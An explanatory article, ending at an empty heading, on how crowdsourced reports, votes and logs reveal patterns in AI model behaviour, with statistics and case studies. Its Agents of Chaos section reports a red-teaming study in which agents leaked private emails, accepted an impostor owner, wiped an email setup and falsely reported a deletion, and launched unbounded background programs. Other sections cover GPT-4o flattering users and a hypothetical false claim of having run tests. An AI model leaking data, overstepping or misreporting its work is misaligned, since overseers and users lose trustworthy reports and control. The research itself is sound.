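# Crowdsourced evaluation of AI models: how many evaluators reveal patterns of model behaviour

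## What crowdsourced evaluation collects

Crowdsourced evaluation of AI models means studying how a model behaves by collecting votes on its answers, complaints, test questions and logs of use from many people outside the company that built it. Most of these models are language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which write text in reply to a user's message (the prompt). In November 2025, for example, users complained that ChatGPT's new model, GPT-5.1, was oddly overfamiliar. Its developer, OpenAI, then searched the model's answers for verbal tics and found that use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). A user who saw the word in only one answer would have taken it for a joke.

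It takes many answers to see a pattern in a language model's behaviour because the model has no fixed answer to a prompt. It computes probabilities for the possible next words, and the software then draws one at random, as Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains for Claude, the company's own model. The same prompt can therefore produce a good answer in one run and a bad one in the next. Questions about behaviour are thus questions about how often the model does something in a hundred or a thousand runs. A screenshot of one answer shows little more than that the answer is possible.

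*Assessing Large Language Models*, an essay from the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), describes two usual ways developers test their models before release. These are red-teaming, in which contractors or experts write prompts to provoke bad output, and benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with a marking scheme. The essay objects that millions of users will find uses that a small team never thought to try.

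The system being tested also changes. Most people use a model through a service hosted by its developer, who can alter the service at any time without telling them. In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code, its programming assistant. It lowered the default for how long the model reasons before answering. It tried to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle, but a bug caused the clearing to repeat on every turn. It then added an instruction to keep answers short. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced a month of complaints to these changes and acknowledged that its own evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems users described. It credited users who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples with making the fixes possible.

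### What counts as a behaviour pattern

A behaviour pattern is something a model does repeatedly, under conditions one can describe, at a rate one can estimate. "GPT-5.1 is annoying" includes neither conditions nor a rate, but OpenAI's later finding about goblins meets the definition. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses at the time but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, or roughly 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

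Most patterns first come to light as a single odd answer, and sometimes that answer alone justifies a repair. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021), a study of 15 cases in which users investigated algorithms they had met in daily life, separates complaints that rest on one instance from complaints that need a comparison. Only the second kind asserts a pattern. When Google Photos labelled a photograph of Black people "gorillas", nobody had to show how often it did so. But when the researcher Latanya Sweeney searched for her own name and saw advertisements for arrest records, she had to compare searches for many Black-sounding names with searches for other names before she could claim discrimination.

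Capability scores, such as the share of programming tasks a model solves, measure how often it succeeds but not what it does when it fails. Anthropic eventually measured a 3% drop on one evaluation after the instruction to be brief, which showed that coding got worse but not how. The complaints about the clearing bug were vaguer but more informative, since users described forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool.

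An incident is harm that has occurred, and a single answer that is never repeated can cause one. A pattern can last for months without hurting anyone, as the goblins did. A preference is a judgement about behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that some people found the goblins delightful and others found them annoying, but both groups could have agreed on how often the goblins appeared.

A habit that appears in only one language still fits the definition, because the language is one of the conditions. Shen and colleagues record that a computer engineer found that Google Translate turned the Persian for "condolences" into the English "congratulations" when the phrase addressed people of certain countries, including Lebanon. Other users tried their own examples and found the same error for some other nations. A tester who worked only in English would never have found it, and an average over all languages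 would have hidden it.

Faults in the serving software are harder to recognise. In late August and early September 2025, some people who wrote to Claude in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the reply. The behaviour recurred, and Anthropic could later state the conditions exactly (three models, one type of server chip, nine days at most), but the cause was a misconfigured server, not the model's training. A user could not have known this from a transcript alone. Sending the same prompts to the same model through another company's cloud would have helped, because Anthropic says the fault did not affect third-party platforms, so those replies should not have contained the stray characters.

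Crowdsourced evaluation also collects evidence of biases that are visible only across thousands of answers, which no single contributor can establish. In the goblin case, users complained about overfamiliarity in general. A safety researcher who had run into a few goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included in the check, and OpenAI could count them because it had access to all the traffic. The company then found a cause that no user could have found. During training, the signal that rewarded a nerdy style had scored answers with creature words above answers to the same problem without them in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined.

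### Four kinds of contribution

Contributors, paid or unpaid, supply their evidence in four forms.

| Contribution | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | Which of two answers to the same prompt a contributor chose | The reason for the choice, and how often the model behaves that way |
| Report | A contributor's account of one or more interactions, with or without the transcript | The interactions that nobody thought worth reporting |
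| Contributed test | How many models score on a set of prompts with a scoring rule, written by an outsider | Whatever its writer did not think to ask |
| Session record | The log of a user's work with a model: messages, tool calls (commands the model issues to other software) and errors | What the user wanted, unless the user wrote it down |

Votes are easy to collect, and a public site such as Arena can gather them in very large numbers. However, a rater can prefer an answer that the person who asked the question could not have used. Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) set out to measure this gap in *MonitrLLM*. They built a browser extension with a five-field form that links the transcript of a ChatGPT conversation to the user's purpose, the user's account of how it went and a satisfaction score. Over two weeks, 26 students submitted 206 reports. Average satisfaction was 4.19 out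 of 5, but in 23.1% of cases the students did not get what they came for. Conversations of several turns failed at 2.5 times the rate of single exchanges, although a company might take a long conversation as a sign of keen interest. The 23.1% figure describes the submitted reports rather than ChatGPT's overall failure rate, because the students chose which conversations to submit, and the ones they left out may have gone better or worse.

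Session records avoid some of that selection because the software writes the log whether or not anything notable happens. During the Claude Code complaints of 2026, Stella Laurenzo published an audit of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. According to InfoQ (2026), she found that Claude had moved from researching first to editing first, which would be hard to see in any one session. Anthropic's own account describes closely matching symptoms but does not verify every claim she made. Logs show what happened much better than they explain why, and a change in the mix of tasks can look like a change in the model.

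A contributed test is the most similar of the four to a developer's own benchmark. Its advantage over the others is that anyone can rerun the same prompts after an update to see whether the model itself has changed or only its users' mood has.

### From noticing to confirmation

Someone notices odd behaviour and reports it, and others pool what they have seen. Someone must then replay the reported prompt, running it many times with controls, to see whether and how often the behaviour recurs. The pattern is confirmed if the behaviour recurs at a measurable rate and the obvious rival explanations fail. An apparent pattern that disappears during replay is a false signal.

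Pooling reports can mislead because it assumes that everyone is evaluating the same thing. In August 2025, another of Anthropic's bugs sent some requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, it affected 16% of requests for one model. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users repeatedly got poor answers while others saw nothing wrong. The contradictory reports looked to the company like random variation.

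Shen and colleagues call the user-led version of this process everyday algorithm auditing, in which users detect, understand or question problematic machine behaviour during ordinary use. They describe four phases, from initiation through raising awareness and testing hypotheses to some form of remedy, and note that many cases stop early. Their main example is Twitter's image cropping. In September 2020 a user posted a screenshot of a video call between himself and a darker-skinned colleague. Twitter's software cropped previews around the point it rated most likely to draw the eye, and the preview showed only the lighter-skinned man. He swapped the two halves of the picture and got the same result. Other users tested their own images. One widely shared test put the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long picture, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end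 he was at. To check whether his red tie explained the result, the testers swapped the two men's ties, and the preview still showed McConnell.

These were real controls, but they didn't show how often the software favoured one group, as one user said at the time. A user also ran 92 trials with faces from a research dataset, but in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, the company's own study, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) considered that too few to settle the matter. Twitter had tested the system before release, with 200 trials for each pair of groups, and its *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) says that the company's analyses had shown no racial or gender bias. In 200 trials, though, chance alone can move a fair algorithm's results about seven percentage points from an even split, so the test could easily miss a small bias. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our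 image cropping algorithm* (2021) reports that the larger test found a departure from parity of 4% in favour of white people over Black people (7% among women, 2% among men) and 8% in favour of women over men. The users were right about the direction of the racial bias, though anyone who judged by the viral examples would have expected a much larger one. Their gender examples suggested the opposite of what the test found, since they had noted pictures in which the software chose men over women.

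Users also complained that the same software produced previews that cut off women's heads and centred on their chests. The first such case, in January 2019, drew a handful of people and hardly any testing. When Twitter tested the claim on 100 images per group, about three crops in a hundred missed the head, and those landed on things like the number on a sports jersey. The company reported no evidence of the fault. Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane, in *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, noticed that the users' examples were tall, full-body photographs taken at red-carpet events in front of walls covered with logos. They collected 336 photographs of women that fitted this description, and Twitter's algorithm produced the bad crop in 138 of them, or 41%, with rates from 19% to 79% depending on the event. Often the crop had centred on a logo. Twitter's low figure holds for the images it tried,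 but that sample did not recreate the conditions under which the fault is common.

In two other cases in the same study, the better-supported complaint got less attention. Small-business owners suspected the review site Yelp of hiding favourable reviews of firms that declined to buy advertising. Nearly 700 lawsuits followed, but none succeeded and nobody proved the bias. Guests on Booking.com discovered that the worst mark in every category still gave a hotel 2.5 out of 10. Anyone could confirm this by filling in the form, but it got little publicity. Yelp's business owners had a forum, while Booking.com's guests had no way to talk to one another on the site.

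Everyday audits also depend on somebody happening to notice a fault. In *End-User Audits*, Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022) tried to give people without technical training a way to search for faults. With their tool, IndieLabel, users examined Perspective API, a widely used program that rates how toxic a comment is. According to Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022), the user rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale, and the tool uses these ratings to predict how the user would rate a much larger set. It then shows, topic by topic, where Perspective's ratings differ from these predictions, and the user picks examples and writes them up for the developer. An audit takes about half an hour. Because the predicted ratings are guesses, they can help find possible faults, but any claim of a fault has to rest on the user's own reading of the examples.

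Seventeen participants found problems that expert audits had already documented, and some that experts had under-reported, such as veiled hate speech that the program let through and reclaimed slurs that it flagged. They disagreed on one topic, a slur for people with intellectual disabilities. Some objected to it only when the writer used it as an insult, and others objected to any use. More replay would not have settled this, because they were disagreeing about what the program should do.

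## Why many evaluators find what a few miss, and what their reports prove

A team that tests a model in 2,000 conversations will probably never meet a behaviour that occurs once in 5,000. If p is the probability that the behaviour occurs in any one conversation, the probability that it stays away for n conversations in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of meeting it at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

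If a behaviour occurs in one of every 5,000 conversations, a team that runs 2,000 conversations has about a 33% chance of seeing it at least once. The team would need about 15,000 conversations to raise that chance to 95%. A million conversations from users would contain about 200 occurrences.

The real gap is wider. According to Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developers' test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in public use answer billions a day. Their version of the formula replaces the single p with an elicitation probability for each query, which is the share of answers that would show the behaviour if one sampled many answers to that query.

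This matters for how a team uses its 2,000 conversations. Suppose the behaviour occurs 20% of the time on one in every thousand prompts that users send, and never on the others. The average rate is still 1 in 5,000. A team that tries 2,000 different user prompts once each still has a 33% chance of seeing the behaviour, but a team that picks 20 prompts and runs each a hundred times has only about a 2% chance. Much of a crowd's advantage therefore comes from the variety of its prompts. If the testers' prompts are unlike the users' prompts, the rate in the test may be zero, in which case more tests with the same kind of prompt will not find the behaviour.

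Developers can recover some of this without a crowd. Jones and colleagues estimated how likely each query in a small set was to elicit a behaviour, took the ten highest probabilities, and extrapolated from them to the worst query in a much larger set. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. But the method works only for a behaviour that somebody has already defined, and nobody at OpenAI would have thought to forecast goblins. The test queries must also resemble the real ones.

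### Why a pile of reports is weak evidence

Users will notice only some of those 200 occurrences and report fewer still. Suppose that 1% of the occurrences lead to a report, and that in one out of every 10,000 ordinary conversations the user reports the same behaviour by mistake, perhaps after misreading the answer or forgetting an earlier instruction.

| | Conversations | Chance of a report | Reports |
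|---|---|---|---|
| The behaviour occurred | 200 | 1 in 100 | 2 |
| It did not occur | 999,800 | 1 in 10,000 | about 100 |

About 2% of the reports are true. If the behaviour did not exist, the developer would still receive about 100 reports, and that number could easily be ten higher or lower by chance. The number of reports is therefore almost no guide to whether the behaviour is real. More conversations don't change the proportions, since ten million would produce 20 true reports and 1,000 false ones. In principle, someone could detect the 2% excess in a large enough total, but only if they already knew the rate of mistaken reports to within 2%.

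These rates are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If users report one in ten occurrences of a fault and file a false report in only one of every 100,000 conversations, there will be 20 true reports and 10 false ones. These rates better fit a fault that is hard to miss and hard to report by mistake, such as Thai characters in the middle of an English reply. False reports are much more likely for a complaint such as "the model has become lazy", because any poor answer can pass for an example.

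Even in the bad case, the reports are useful. One report in 51 is true, whereas only one conversation in 5,000 contains the behaviour, so reading a report is about a hundred times as likely to turn up a real case as reading a random conversation. A developer who reads all 102 reports can expect to find two real cases, while reading 102 random conversations would give about a 2% chance of finding at least one.

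### When a thousand reports are worth twenty

Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 is the best-known mathematical support for the intuition that a hundred people are unlikely to be wrong about the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a group voting between two alternatives, one of which is correct. The theorem assumes that each voter has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that each voter is right or wrong independently of the others. As the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), the majority becomes more likely to be right, and its probability of being right approaches certainty. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 voters is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%.

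This result depends on its premises. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the same arithmetic makes the majority of 101 wrong in about 98% of cases. Independence is also hard to secure. People who never speak to one another can still make the same mistake because they have seen the same misleading evidence or think about the question in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such influences common causes. For example, if two strangers have both read that a chatbot got worse last week, their reports that it got worse are no longer independent.

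In realistic cases, the theorem's premises of independence and competence tend to conflict. If everyone has read the same article, their remaining errors may be independent once that common cause is taken as given. But if the article is wrong, most of its readers may be wrong too, and adding more readers then makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) describe the independence premise as "notoriously violated" and prove a more modest theorem in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups.

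Complaints resemble the votes of Condorcet's jury even less. Every juror votes, but users who have seen nothing odd do not usually write in to say so. A thousand complaints may therefore come from a user base of a thousand or of ten million, and the count alone is not enough to tell which.

Statisticians have a way to put a number on what correlation costs. The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the correlated ones at hand. If every pair of observations has the same correlation r, then n of them are worth

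n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here r is 0 when one contributor's judgement gives no information about another's, and 1 when all contributors always judge alike. *The Effective Sample Size and an Alternative Small-Sample Degrees-of-Freedom Method* (Faes, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2009) derives the formula and shows that it also holds for yes-or-no data. With a correlation of only 0.05, 1,000 reports provide about as much information as 20 independent ones. The first 100 are equivalent to about 17 independent reports, and the next 900 add fewer than three. The effective number of reports can never exceed 1/r, which is 20 in this case, however many arrive.

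Small correlations also weaken evidence in ordinary research. Faes and colleagues reanalysed two cancer trials with 793 patients in total. Survival times within a trial correlated at just 0.038, yet this reduced the effective sample size to 49. After they accounted for this, a result with p below 0.0001 was no longer statistically significant.

The ceiling applies to a single cluster in which all evaluators are equally linked to each other. If the 1,000 reports came instead from ten unconnected communities of a hundred people, with the same correlation of 0.05 within each, they would be equivalent to about 168 independent reports. Collecting from unconnected communities is therefore useful even if each one supplies fewer reports.

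Replacing people with AI judges does not solve the problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether the first sentence in a pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer for each pair was the majority view of 100 human annotators. On the main set of 1,000 pairs, the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The models' majority vote was right 72% of the time, but independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong on about one pair in eleven. Giving the more accurate judges more weight recovered little of the lost accuracy.

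The most obvious shared cause of users' reports is a viral post, which can multiply their number even if the model has not changed. If a post makes people ten times as likely to report what they think they have seen, the 2 true reports in the earlier example become 20, the 100 false ones become 1,000, and a chart of complaints appears to show a sudden decline in quality.

When a thousand people copy the same riddle into a model, their results may be good evidence of how it answers that riddle, provided that those who got a normal answer report it too. The same results are poor evidence of how the model behaves otherwise. Shared expectations are harder to detect than copied prompts, because they leave no copied text in the reports. Someone who expects a model to flatter may mistake ordinary politeness for flattery.

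A real fault, such as a broken server, can also produce a burst of similar complaints, and those complaints are right. It helps to check what else the reporters have in common. Reports that predate the viral post, or come from people working in another language on unrelated tasks, deserve much more weight than another reply in a long thread.

### Proving that it can happen

One verified transcript is enough to show that a model can behave in a certain way. For some harms, that is the claim that matters, because a single occurrence would be too many. Selected transcripts cannot establish how often the model behaves that way, no matter how many there are.

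In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set out to prove that vulnerabilities exist in AI agents, which are language models connected to other software so that they can act as well as write. They ran six agents, each with file storage, a virtual machine on which it could run commands, and access to email and the chat service Discord. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers made ordinary requests of the agents and tried to break them. The eleven main case studies include agents that gave private emails to strangers and one that accepted an impostor as its owner. Shapira and colleagues argue that showing a system is robust takes extensive evidence, but one concrete counterexample is enough to show it is vulnerable.

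In the first case, a researcher told an agent named Ash a fictional password in confidence and later asked it to delete the email that contained the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting email and eventually proposed resetting the whole account. Once the researcher approved, Ash wiped its own email setup and said the secret was gone. Ash's owner then opened the mailbox on the email provider's website and found the message still there.

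That is enough to prove that an agent can report a deletion that never happened, but the proof came from the mailbox. The transcript alone contains a confident statement that the job is done, and it would have read the same if the agent had done the job. Verification usually has to go beyond the transcript. At a minimum, someone must establish that the text is complete and unaltered, which model produced it, and what instructions the model had already received. A screenshot that starts halfway through a conversation may leave out the message in which the user asked for the strange behaviour. Shapira (2026) put chat logs and session transcripts on the project's website, also called *Agents of Chaos*, so that outsiders can check the account.

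The website lists 16 incidents, of which ten are vulnerabilities and six are cases of safe behaviour. The researchers chose the incidents for what they illustrated, did not document every unsuccessful attempt, and say they were not trying to estimate rates, so ten in sixteen is not a failure rate. A single outcome could also be misleading. When a researcher separately asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied, although both ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had the same owner.

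An existence claim also applies only to the conditions in which the behaviour was observed. The team let people other than the owners talk to the agents directly, against the security advice for OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents. The cases therefore prove what such agents can do in a shared setting, and a more careful installation might have prevented some of them.

Even a claim that something happened once can be wrong. Two of the agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and shut one down. In fact, a user had been stepping in every few messages to keep them talking. The team then tried to produce a loop deliberately in four ways. In the first attempt, the agent stopped by itself after about three minutes. In another, two agents instructed to reply to each other continued for about an hour before ending the exchange themselves. The original loop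 was a false signal, but this test showed that a long and wasteful exchange was possible. One of the other attempts revealed a fault that nobody had reported. When asked to monitor a file, an agent started two background programs with no stopping condition and declared the setup complete.

### Measuring how often it happens

To support a claim about how often a model does something, an investigator needs to repeat the request that produced the behaviour. Suppose a user reports that a model claimed to have run a program's tests when it had not. An investigator sends the same request 200 times, each in a fresh session, and checks the logs. The false claim appears in 6 runs, or 3%.

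Another 200 runs would probably give a slightly different figure, so the result needs an interval. A common choice for rare events is the Wilson interval. If p̂ is the observed share, n the number of runs and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z√( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

For 6 hits in 200 runs, the Wilson interval is about 1.4% to 6.4%. The simpler textbook formula gives 0.6% to 5.4%, which is too low at both ends because it treats the uncertainty as symmetrical even when the rate is close to zero. With 2,000 runs and the same share of hits, the Wilson interval would narrow to 2.3% to 3.8%.

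The 3% is the rate of false claims for this request under these settings, not across all conversations. If one conversation in 150 contains a request like this one, and the others never produce false claims, the overall rate is 1 in 5,000. The investigator can measure the rate for this request with a few hundred runs, but to calculate the overall rate, the investigator also needs to know what users ask, and outsiders seldom know this.

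Failing to reproduce a report does not by itself show that the report was wrong. A behaviour that never appears in 200 runs could still occur at a rate of up to about 1.5%. The investigator may also have failed to recreate what triggered it, such as a long preceding conversation or an agent's memory files, which the agent may have since rewritten. Investigators can call a report a false signal only after enough runs, under conditions close enough to the original, that the behaviour should have appeared.

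Replaying the prompt shows how often the behaviour occurs, but not why. To test a cause, the investigator needs a control, which is a second set of runs that differs in one respect only. If the user suspects that the model makes false claims when told to hurry, the control is the same request without the words about hurrying. Suppose 6 of 200 runs of the original request contain a false claim, and none of 200 control runs do. If hurrying made no difference, a difference at least this large would occur about 3% of the time. If one control run also contains a false claim, that figure rises to about 12%, and the evidence that hurrying is the cause becomes weak, though the behaviour may still be real in both versions.

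It also helps if the investigator defines a hit before the runs begin and has the answers judged by someone who doesn't know which version of the prompt produced them. The runs are best spread over several days, because if all 200 go to one faulty server within a minute, they are correlated in the same way as the reports were.

The coverage formula also gives the chance of a false confirmation. By convention, researchers often accept a result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time. An investigator who tests 20 baseless suspicions by that standard has a chance of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, of "confirming" at least one. Crowds raise suspicions by the hundred, so this is a constant danger. One remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of suspicions tested, which for 20 suspicions lowers it from 5% to 0.25%. The result about hurrying, at 3%, would not meet that stricter threshold.

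A more intuitive remedy is to repeat the test with new runs on each suspicion that passed. A baseless suspicion passes twice only about once in 400 tries. The second set of runs also gives a fairer estimate of the rate, since the first set probably passed partly by luck. For the same reason, the answer in the original report should never count as a hit.

### Patterns that no single user can see

Reports depend on somebody noticing a problem, and some behaviour gives individual users nothing to notice. Suppose a model advises job applicants on whether to ask for a higher salary, and recommends asking to 50% of men and 45% of women with the same qualifications. It gives sensible reasons each time. A woman who is advised against asking can't tell that a man in her position would have been more likely to be encouraged, so there will probably be no reports, however many people the pattern affects.

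The pattern appears only when answers are compared, as in Latanya Sweeney's searches. A language model's answers also vary randomly, so two friends who compare what they were told will often find a difference when there is no bias, and will often miss a real bias. An investigator would need about 1,600 answers for each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 50% and 45%.

There are two practical ways to get them. Many users can contribute their conversations along with some facts about themselves, but men and women may also phrase their questions differently, which makes it hard to tell what the model was responding to. Or the investigator can write the requests and change only the name or the stated sex, which isolates the cause but relies on invented applicants. With a large enough collection of real conversations, the investigator can combine the two by taking requests that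 people actually sent, swapping the detail in question, and running each version many times.

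## Complaints from ordinary use

People who use a chatbot every day are often the first to notice that it has changed, but their complaints usually describe a symptom without identifying the cause. In several cases since 2023, a developer or outside researcher has traced a complaint or an odd answer to its source and published the result. Two other claims from 2023 spread widely, but people who checked them found little support for them.

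### Glitch tokens

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) found the earliest of these cases while looking for something else, as they describe in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*. Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. The model represents each token by a long row of numbers called an embedding. Rumbelow and Watkins grouped the tokens of OpenAI's GPT models by the similarity of their embeddings and looked up the token closest to the centre of each group. The same few strings kept turning up, including "SolidGoldMagikarp" and "TheNitromeFan". A web search didn't explain them, so the researchers asked ChatGPT, which repeated "SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute" and "TheNitromeFan" as "182".

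ChatGPT was awkward to test because users could not control the randomness of its answers and OpenAI kept changing the model. The token "Smartstocks" came back as "Followers" at first and as "406" a couple of weeks later. Rumbelow and Watkins therefore switched to a GPT-3 model and set its temperature to 0, so that it always picked the most probable next token. The same prompt should then give the same answer, but with many of the strange tokens it still didn't. They asked this model to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens on the list, and it managed all but a few thousand. They gave the rest to ChatGPT in batches of 50, which cut the number to 374. Of these, 241 were mostly fragments such as "ysics", which ChatGPT completed to "physics". The other 133 or so made ChatGPT stall or invent something, or drew bizarre or insulting answers from the GPT-3 model. Because Rumbelow and Watkins had tried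 every token, they could also calculate that the fault affected about one token in 380.

They suspected a mismatch between two sets of text. OpenAI had built the token list from scraped web pages but trained the models on a more carefully selected collection. A Reddit username could therefore have its own token even though it hardly ever appeared in the training data.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, tested this explanation on other models. Their method selects the 2% of tokens with the most suspicious embeddings and prompts the model to repeat each one. A token counts as confirmed if the probability the model gives it never reaches 1%. OLMo's training data is public, so they could also count how often each token occurred in it, and the suspicious embeddings did belong to the rarest tokens. When they tested nearly all of OLMo's tokens, they confirmed 191, compared with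 175 from the 2% alone, so the shortcut missed few. Comparing models gave stronger support for the explanation. GPT-NeoX 20B, which was trained on the same data as its tokenizer, had only 10 confirmed tokens, while OLMo, which uses the same tokenizer but was trained on different data, had more than 170.

OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT by 14 February 2023, after about two months of work by Rumbelow and Watkins, although the tokens still produced strange answers from GPT-3. This case is better established than most later ones because outsiders could examine the inside of openly available models and didn't need the developer to confirm anything.

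### Flattery that passed its tests

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, agreed with them too readily, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company spent two days monitoring early use and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

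OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which are sets of prompts that it runs before release, had "generally looked good". It had also run an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged flattery. OpenAI didn't measure flattery in the evaluations it used to decide on releases either. It weighed the testers' unease against the users' approval and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

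The complaints and the A/B test both came from ordinary users, but they can disagree because a thumbs-up records what someone thought of one answer, and a person may enjoy a compliment at first but distrust the model when it keeps giving them. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post on the matter, OpenAI admitted to putting too much weight on short-term feedback. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that reward the model during training. OpenAI was therefore using the same kind of approval to train the model and to judge the result, so any bias in the ratings would have affected both.

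The cause of the flattery is less certain. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but together had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI published no figures for how often the model flattered people before and after the update, and once the rollback was complete, outsiders could no longer use ChatGPT to measure the updated model's flattery. OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery to its release process and to let doubts like the testers' block a launch even when the A/B results are good.

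### Faults outside the model

Anthropic has published two accounts of complaints that Claude had become worse. In both cases, the causes were in the servers or the software around the model, and the model itself was unchanged.

The complaints of 2025 started in early August, and Anthropic opened an investigation late that month. It found three bugs, including one that sent requests to the wrong type of server and one that produced stray Thai and Chinese characters. At first the routing bug affected only 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers caused many more requests to be misrouted. Complaints jumped the same day, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with the change. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

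The third bug shows how hard it can be to reproduce a real fault. Anthropic's software used a fast approximate method to find the most probable candidates for the next token, and on one type of chip this method sometimes returned completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 hid the problem until late August, when Anthropic removed the workaround because it believed it had fixed the underlying cause. The fault depended on conditions such as how many requests the chip was processing together and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Even a complete user transcript would not record these conditions.

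Users' reports also helped to show which models this bug affected. Anthropic first saw it in Haiku 3.5 and withdrew the faulty code there on 4 September. It then noticed that complaints about Opus 3 fitted the same bug. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public log of the incident, records this link on 12 September. Anthropic's engineers could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, but they removed the code there anyway.

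Anthropic gives several reasons why its evaluations missed these problems. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a task can still end with the right answer. The evaluation scores also varied enough by chance to hide a moderate decline. And the company's privacy rules limit engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. Users who pressed the feedback button therefore gave Anthropic's staff evidence they might not otherwise have been able to see.

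Some of the first complaints may have coincided with a real bug without being caused by it. In early August, at least 99% of requests to Sonnet 4 were going to the correct servers, and the other two bugs did not yet exist.

The 2026 complaints about Claude Code had three separate causes, one of which Anthropic had known about from the start. On 4 March, it lowered the default amount of reasoning after its tests showed that this made answers slightly less intelligent but waits much shorter. A notice in the product explained the change. Users also said that Claude Code felt less intelligent, but they disagreed with Anthropic about whether the extra speed was worth it.

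The bug that kept clearing Claude's earlier reasoning was much harder to find. It had gone undetected through human and automated code reviews, several layers of automated tests and the staff's own use of the product. It affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them suppressed the bug in most sessions, even when employees tested a version meant for the public. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. The bug probably also explained a separate complaint that users were reaching their usage limits too quickly. Anthropic caches recently processed text so that it can handle the next request with less computation, and each clearing made the cached text useless. When two seemingly unrelated complaints begin at the same time, it is worth looking for a common cause.

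The third change was an instruction for Claude to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had tested it internally for several weeks and found no harm. It found the 3% drop only when it used a broader set of evaluations and removed the instructions one line at a time to measure each one's effect. The changes did not affect the interface through which programmers send requests directly to the model, so outsiders could have run a simpler test. Running the same task there and in Claude Code, with the same settings, could have shown them that the model was not the cause.

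### Goblins

OpenAI investigated the goblins in several rounds. The first count, in November 2025, also showed a 52% rise in "gremlin", but OpenAI says the numbers did not look especially alarming. After the launch of GPT-5.4, users and employees noticed a larger increase, and a second analysis pointed to the "Nerdy" personality and the reward signal behind it. OpenAI withdrew the personality in mid-March 2026.

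That explained the goblins in Nerdy answers but not those elsewhere in ChatGPT. OpenAI therefore tracked how often answers mentioned the creatures during training, with and without the Nerdy instructions. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, although the reward applied only to answers with the instructions. OpenAI attributes the spread to its reuse of some of a model's answers as examples in later training. It found many mentions of goblins and gremlins among the examples for the next model, GPT-5.5, along with suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate, so a word count alone would have wrongly included them in the pattern.

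GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, although it never had a Nerdy personality. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. Withdrawing the personality was therefore not enough to stop the mentions, as one would expect if the habit had already entered the training data.

Users' original complaint, in November, was that the model was overfamiliar, which is difficult to measure. OpenAI counted verbal tics, found one and explained it thoroughly, but its account leaves out whether the model became less familiar afterwards.

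### The claim that GPT-4 had got worse

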